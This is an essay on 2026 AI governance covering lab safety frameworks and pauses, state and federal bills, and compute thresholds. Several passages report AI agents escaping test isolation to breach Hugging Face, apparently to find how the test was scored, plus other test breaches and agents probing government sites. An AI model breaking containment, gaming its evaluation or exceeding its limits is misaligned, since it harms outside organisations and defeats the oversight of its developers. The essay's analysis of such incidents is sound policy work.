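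Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on whether the new security requirements were the missing safeguards for the Critical level. If they were, OpenAI could continue work that met them; otherwise, it should have stopped all further development. OpenAI decided this itself, and it was writing the requirements in the same weeks it applied them to Astra.

OpenAI was also late in updating its framework, which it had expected to do before reaching this point. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to revise the framework. Six weeks later, and more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for training that would include "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

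OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule and read its wording generously, though a strict critic could call this a breach. The company slowed down, added safeguards and published its reasons, and a company without a framework might have done none of this. But the 2023 version would have been harder to satisfy, because it required that Astra with its safeguards give attackers no more than a boost in productivity, and a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent is not enough to establish that. The company imagined in 2023 also had six months' warning, whereas OpenAI learned about the problem in a few days.

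### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do.

Anthropic revised one of its promises fairly early. In 2023 it had promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that ASL-4 still lacked a full definition. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October 2024 and that its current policy did state which capabilities would require ASL-4. The original promise had also included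 detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, but these were no longer part of the policy.

Anthropic's website didn't highlight this change in its main list of changes, although a marked-up copy of the policy discussed it. The change meant Anthropic could follow its current policy while failing to do something it had promised in 2023. Any company that writes its own rules can do the same, so outsiders have to compare its conduct with earlier versions of its policy as well as the latest.

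The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Under the new version, it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. A serious argument for this position is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, who would build the dangerous model anyway, and would then have less influence over what happens next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still argued in November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

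Obsolete had already responded to the earlier revision by asking what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic made the 2026 change openly, which answers part of that complaint. But a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are close, since that is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Amodei himself says the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company that will pause only if it has a significant lead may therefore never pause, however dangerous its model.

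### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training within six months of Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlining its account of Anthropic's decision "The end of voluntary pauses".

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In its research clusters, OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and gradually restored this access under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still delaying some smaller experiments.

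These measures were expensive. OpenAI began to monitor every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Outsiders can't check that figure, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have spent less.

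A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the companies seemed to have swapped roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. They differed less in practice, since Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it, too, had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and had halted outside cyber evaluations.

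OpenAI paused again in late September, this time suspending most tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

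OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and said it made such decisions because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the strongest case of restraint so far, because the company held back a planned product rather than just fixing a flaw in it.

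By August, employees of the leading companies had also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their signatures don't commit their employers to anything, though Axios presents the letter as a joint step by the companies. "Pacing" can also mean almost any speed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes it to mean that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. By that definition, a two-week pause may be ample or far too short, depending on how much work remains.

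In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator with access like an employee's could see whether a company follows its framework from day to day, including during training, when a Critical model may already be dangerous. The compliance studies could not observe this. The arrangement's value will depend on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish, and a company could still end it. Amodei has since proposed that the law require such access.

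Amodei announced Anthropic's own delay on 30 November. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading companies are so close together. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

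Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models but had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. The delay to pretraining is easier to interpret, though nobody outside Anthropic can verify that the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

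### Commitments, incidents or pressure?

The timing of a slowdown is some evidence of what caused it. A company keeping its word should slow down when a model reaches a threshold the company has named, whether or not anything has gone wrong, while one reacting to an incident should slow down after the incident, whatever its policy requires.

OpenAI's handling of Astra looks most like a kept commitment. OpenAI acted within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, a level it had first described almost three years earlier, even though Astra had hurt nobody and was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Altman also described the response as keeping a commitment, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. But the attack had happened only a few weeks before, and OpenAI named both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.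 The commitment might have had less effect if the attack had not happened.

The incident is the better explanation for the two-week pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* attributes the pause to the attack, and OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately afterwards, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. The September pause also followed an incident, and in both cases the framework had failed to ensure adequate controls beforehand. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all training and evaluation that used tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

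Pressure from employees is harder to measure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams. Departing researchers take skills that competitors want, so a developer may fear losing them more than it fears outside criticism. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long the restraint would last. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

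Anthropic's delay was not tied to a specific commitment or an incident. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its general pledge to pause, and it says that nothing went wrong. It may have sincerely believed that its safeguards needed more work, but it also had reasons to want to look careful. Amodei had been calling publicly for a slower pace since September, and two members of Congress had proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. The delay probably also had a downside for the company, because it came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a setback to its next model could worry investors.

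Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked Amodei's essay but argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions, including its lobbying, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, warned that the model-by-model approval Amodei wanted could legitimize dangerous work, since nobody can yet reliably determine what a future model might do.

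Anthropic's limits on itself are also looser than those Amodei wants for everyone. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, while he suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days in his outline for a law. He can defend the difference, because waiting puts a company behind its rivals only if they don't wait too. OpenAI made a similar argument for common standards a few hours after his essay appeared, but did not say how to enforce them.

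## Did the early groundwork help when serious incidents came in 2026?

When AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, American lawmakers had three state laws to copy and a nearly finished federal bill. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response. The early work has clearly influenced the bills that members of Congress propose, but so far it has had little effect on which laws they pass.

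### Why preparation might matter

The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent processes: people notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections or the public mood change what politicians will support. Large policy changes become possible when all three line up, as when a disaster draws attention to a problem for which somebody already has an acceptable solution. The window soon closes because attention moves on.

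In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm hypothesizes that if the chance to pass an AI law ends before anyone can write a good one, existing proposals would determine what passes. The post gives three American examples. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a short proposal that Treasury officials had drafted months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that drew on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

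These examples are weaker support than they look. Washington has so many unused drafts that almost anything Congress passes after a crisis will resemble one of them. As gabsherm points out, all three proposals also came from inside the government, so we can't tell from them whether outside advocates could do the same. And a crisis helps whoever has a text ready, whether or not the text is good. Many people think the PATRIOT Act would have been better if Congress had spent longer on it.

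### The window after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created an opportunity for AI policy. Two years later, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the opportunity had been too small to achieve what people hoped. California's governor had just vetoed a safety bill, President Biden's order on AI looked unlikely to survive the change of president, and the EU had used up much of its political goodwill on an unpopular law. Leicht doubted that advocacy during this period had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

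Leicht thought part of the problem was regulating dangers that didn't yet exist. Such a rule imposes its burdens at once, while its benefits come later and go unnoticed. To justify it, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities, and they lost credibility when these didn't appear on time. The fight in California also left opponents who knew each other and knew which arguments worked. He would have preferred advocates to use the opportunity to push for government testing institutes, which met much less resistance and could speak with authority when the next opportunity came.

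He was right about Biden's order, but his main example of lost credibility now looks weak. He wrote that warnings about AI-assisted pathogens had alarmed some officials more than the evidence justified. Within a year, several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The institutes also proved less secure than he had hoped. In June 2026, President Trump set up a testing scheme that gave only a consulting role to the department that houses the American institute.

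### What survived in the states

The Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents.

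State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based much of its successor, SB 53, on those recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. It does not impose a general duty to prevent harm or require outside audits.

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated down to a law close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since restored one of the missing provisions with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

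Congress could also have blocked these laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates senators' support for state regulation, because most of them joined the majority only after a compromise collapsed the night before. Many objections to the moratorium also concerned children and performers rather than catastrophic risks.

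That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a year later, the federal government's main attempts to override those laws still relied on executive action rather than a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

Pressure from Washington worked better on a bill that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's, and a state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the Senate did not pass it. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator in a primary with almost 70 per cent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*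 (2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

### The case for binding rules

By June 2026 at least one leading developer, Anthropic, was calling for more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei explains that Anthropic had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them. He argues that detailed rules would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, and that transparency would supply the evidence for more precise rules later.

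He now thought the evidence had arrived, mainly through Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws. He wanted governments to regulate AI models more like aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block a release, and Anthropic published a draft law that would do this.

This is close to the sequence that Casper and colleagues recommend, in which process rules come first and produce the evidence for stricter ones. But the evidence that changed Amodei's mind came from Anthropic's own tests of Mythos, not from process rules. Anthropic would have learned the same thing without SB 53, which had been in force for only about five months. Amodei also feared that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If he is right, starting with transparency may have been sensible in 2024 but still left governments behind.

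Congress had also begun work on legislation by then. On 4 June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had a draft of the Great American AI Act ready for discussion, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main provisions on frontier models, including transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent bodies to verify companies' claims. The Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal attempt so far but said that Congress should not pass it as written.

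### The breaches

The most serious incident began during an internal test in which OpenAI had AI agents attempt advanced hacking. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were apparently trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

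On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that had been set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

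These events did far less damage than the catastrophes governments had discussed at Bletchley Park. But they did involve AI systems acting outside their developers' control, which people had warned about there. They are therefore a fair, if small, test of what the early work had achieved.

### Who found out, and when?

Hugging Face was the first to announce the breach of its systems, on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Government testers were badly placed to notice the attack sooner because they examine models that developers give them, usually close to release. This attack involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was running on its own systems.

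The groundwork helped the investigation more. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit group, published reports on the breach alongside OpenAI's own. This gave outsiders an independent technical account within about six weeks, which would have been difficult without organisations that already had the staff to write one. But the investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to see what the agents had done, whereas a federal board investigates air crashes in the United States whether or not the airline wants it to.

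Some members of Congress are trying to fill part of this gap with an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched in November with more than two dozen members from both parties. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened after an incident occurs. A caucus has no power to demand records, so it too will depend on what companies choose to share.

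We can learn less from the incidents about whether reporting laws work, because only one of the three state laws was in force and it may not have applied. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer also counts, unless it does so during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. An agent that breaks into another company during a hacking test could meet neither description. The drafters foresaw that a developer might lose control of a model, but they wrote the reporting duty for a more severe outcome than the first one that occurred.

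Without a clear duty to disclose incidents, companies did so unevenly. OpenAI went public within about a day of concluding that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack, though Hugging Face had already announced the breach. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and more than three months after the earliest test it described. Part of such a delay may reflect poor monitoring rather than concealment, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A legal deadline would do little to shorten that part of the delay unless the law also required developers to monitor their tests.

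### Was a usable bill ready?

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. One, the FRONTIER Act, reworked the main part of the June draft. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, its sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting criticism, narrowing the override of state laws and sharpening the rules on audits and reporting. The release quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. The sponsors chose which praise to include, but Bullock's institute had said the June version should not pass.

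The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical incidents. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenues above $50 million, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside organisation continuous access to their records. If that organisation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

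Much of the FRONTIER Act comes from the states. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 had already introduced published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois had required audits. The Act was also meant to replace these laws, and the summary lists all three as ones its clause on state rules would override.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model,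 so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

The FRONTIER Act would cover that breach better. Its summary lists loss of control as a critical incident even if no one is hurt, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The FRONTIER Act had been through seven weeks of public criticism, so its smaller gap is mild evidence that preparation improves a bill. But there are only two bills to compare, and Lieu and Moran may have started theirs before the breach.

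The breach gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a vivid argument for the bill. In the bill's announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a developer's testing environment. Scott Peters, another sponsor, warned that time to get AI policy right was running out. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September.

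### The autumn in Congress

The Senate came closer to a deal but had less in writing. The Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' reporting, summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have required developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in court. The draft would also have overridden state laws.

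On 10 September the senators seemed likely to introduce a bill within about a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties still hadn't agreed on a bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

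In mid-September, Congress had several bipartisan proposals, but none had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognized problem and several solutions but lacked political agreement. Trump opposed new restrictions and dismissed the warnings, while the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. Some Democrats objected to overriding state laws. Within weeks, Trump and six companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord instead.

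The frustration also led to a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would forbid the release of AI superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Existing systems can already do both to some extent, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how the agency and the courts applied the full list of criteria.

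| Measure | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Reasonable care, audits and a shutdown capability | Never became law; the governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published frameworks and incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits | Law, audits begin in 2028 |
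| HB 286, Utah | Safety plans and incident reports | Died in the state Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Proposal; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and shutdown orders | Proposal, in a House committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Duty to prevent catastrophes and power to block models | Stalled in September before the senators could agree on a text |
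| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, and a pause until an agency exists | Proposal, introduced in both houses |

### What did the voters want?

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

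The poll covered AI and data centres together, so it can't separate the voters worried about rogue agents from those worried about electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building a data centre in their own community. In its wider analysis of the result, CBS News (2026) found that economic issues had hurt Trump's party. The election made AI legislation more likely, mostly by changing who controls Congress, but it is weak evidence that the public wanted rules on frontier models in particular.

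The effect on the bills was immediate. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose how much AI is being used to build new AI. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democrats' caucus in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

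Trump can still veto all of these. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, even with no defections of their own. Democrats also disagree about how to organise the work. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but several senators who will lead existing committees have not endorsed the idea. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, said he still hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk next year.

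### How much credit does the early work deserve?

Incidents and voters may have caused nearly all of the policy change, in which case policy would look much the same if nobody had engaged early. Leicht himself suggested in 2024 that moderate harms would probably raise awareness anyway. The surge of bills after July and the changes to the FRONTIER Act after the election both fit this view.

SB 53 became law ten months before the Hugging Face breach, and the Trahan–Obernolte draft and Amodei's essay both appeared in June, so the breach can't have prompted any of them. Amodei changed his mind in response to a new capability, which he knew about because Anthropic had tested Mythos for dangerous skills before releasing it widely. Such tests are a form of early engagement, though a company might well run them for commercial reasons.

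Some of the early attention seems to have achieved very little. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI, and the report that followed in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data then failed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame these failures partly on the forums' secrecy, which they say kept the public from understanding what was at stake. That is hard to establish, because Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one at which Hickok testified, and these didn't lead to a law either.

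Hickok and Rotenberg also observe that the Senate's report mentioned data centres only once. Two years later, data centres had become the AI issue on which voters could act most directly. Early attention can miss the issue that eventually gives a policy its political force, largely as one would expect from Ord's point about nearsightedness.

The states' experiments have a better claim to credit. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia said that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act supports his point, since it borrows from California's and Illinois's laws. Without those laws, congressional staff could still have written a bill after July, but they would have had to invent its definitions and thresholds while there was still a chance to pass it, and without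 a year of argument about similar ones.

Congress hasn't acted, but it is too soon to conclude that the preparation failed. Only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress didn't pass the cyber reporting law that followed SolarWinds until 2022, more than a year after the hack became public. Still, the delay should make people who favour waiting less confident that a government can act as soon as the evidence arrives. After July, Congress had a clear incident, a detailed bill and warnings from the industry, but its members went home to campaign without voting on a federal safety law.

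## Can early rules lock in poor choices?

Congress passed no AI safety law in 2026, so it has no such law to correct. The European Union, Colorado and China wrote AI rules earlier and then revised them, so their experience is a partial test of how easily people can correct early mistakes.

### How a poor rule survives

Lock-in occurs when a rule, standard or technology becomes too costly or politically difficult to change. An early rule may be wrong from the start, for example if legislators restrict certain uses of AI when the danger lies in the models themselves. Or it may fit the technology when it passes but become outdated as the technology changes.

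Several things could keep a poor early rule in place. Companies that have paid to comply may defend it because new competitors would have to pay too. Other governments may copy it, so correcting it everywhere would mean persuading many legislatures. The people who passed it may have used up the political support they would need to replace it.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give an example from nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were studying dozens of types of reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, though even at the time people did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. The US Navy contributed to this by choosing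 these reactors for its submarines before the rule existed, but regulation probably also helped to hold back the alternatives. Engineers are only now returning to some of them. Changing the rule in 1980 would not have made up for the decades of research already missed.

### A law about uses

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of an AI rule that first targeted the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and placing duties on "high-risk" ones, such as those in education and law enforcement. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, the draft was more than 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative", and it didn't constrain agents that act on their own. American state laws of the period were even narrower, such as an Illinois law on AI that evaluates video job interviews.

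Sorting by use works badly for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack. So, late in the process, the drafters added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Act adds further duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

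The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused.

Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes the Code as one more repair to a law that legislators kept designing around the technology of the day. They first wrote rules for systems with particular uses, then had to add general-purpose models. Developers then began to get more out of their models by running them for longer, so training computation and checks before release became poor guides to what a model could do. The Code can also be read more favourably, as keeping details out of the statute so that they are easier to revise. That defence doesn't apply to the 10²⁵ threshold for training computation, which is in the Act itself.

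### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Legislators liked thresholds because more computation had reliably produced more capable models, and developers can calculate the total before training ends. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model while hardly changing the total computation used to train it. Developers use it after the main training to teach a model to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI, a research group, found that OpenAI's o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on mathematics and science questions without much more training computation. Typical reasoning phases in 2025 used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, according to The Decoder. If a model took 8 ×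 10²⁴ operations to train, a reasoning phase of 5 × 10²³ would raise the total by about 6 per cent, to 8.5 × 10²⁴. The model would still be below the EU's threshold, although it might now solve problems that had been far too hard for it.

This gap may shrink as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at the time of use takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A phase that started at 10²³ operations would then need 10²⁷, well above either threshold. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, leaving most further gains from reasoning to come from computation at the time of use.

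The thresholds don't count inference, the computation used to run a trained model. A model can use more inference by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, gets 10,000 times the usual inference, those four tenfold increases are worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training. The model should then perform like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ operations. By the same rule, it would need only 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU's threshold, and about 720 times to match one at 10²⁶.

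These figures are rough because the studies behind the rule of thumb estimate that a tenfold increase in inference is worth anywhere from 0.5 to 1 steps of training. The model given 10,000 times the inference might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations or one trained with 10²⁸. Many methods also reach a point where more inference doesn't help, although developers were quickly raising those limits when Ord wrote. The gains are largest on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so cyberattacks, which depend on programming, remain a concern.

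Counting inference too would cause other problems. Ord points out that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model, whereas the current one is meant to identify dangerous models whoever uses them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that several parties could split the computation, that one agent could store results for another to use later, and that an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use.

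The AI Act counts fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, towards the model's total training computation, but Biden's order didn't specify whether to count it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends counting it only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training computation. The figure comes from an estimate that a model needs about 14.4 per cent more training before its prediction error falls by a statistically significant amount. This rule would exempt many people who adapt models, since fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent as much computation as the original training. However, a reasoning phase of 10²⁴ operations adds only 10 per cent to the computation of a model trained with 10²⁵, so neither this rule nor a full count would show how much the model had improved.

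*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that compute thresholds are still useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, because the largest models exceed the thresholds anyway, as xAI's Grok 3 did in 2025 with more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold is more likely to miss a smaller model that someone has improved cheaply. In the EU, the threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. An outdated threshold therefore does limited harm if the Commission has staff who can find the models the threshold misses.

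The American figure is perhaps the best example so far of an early choice that has stuck. Trump revoked Biden's order, but the figure reappears in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It may have lasted because it still picks out the largest models, or because legislators find it easier to reuse a number than to defend a new one.

### The Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the political deal to 7 May and the final vote to 29 June. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement now begin in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys begin in August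 2028.

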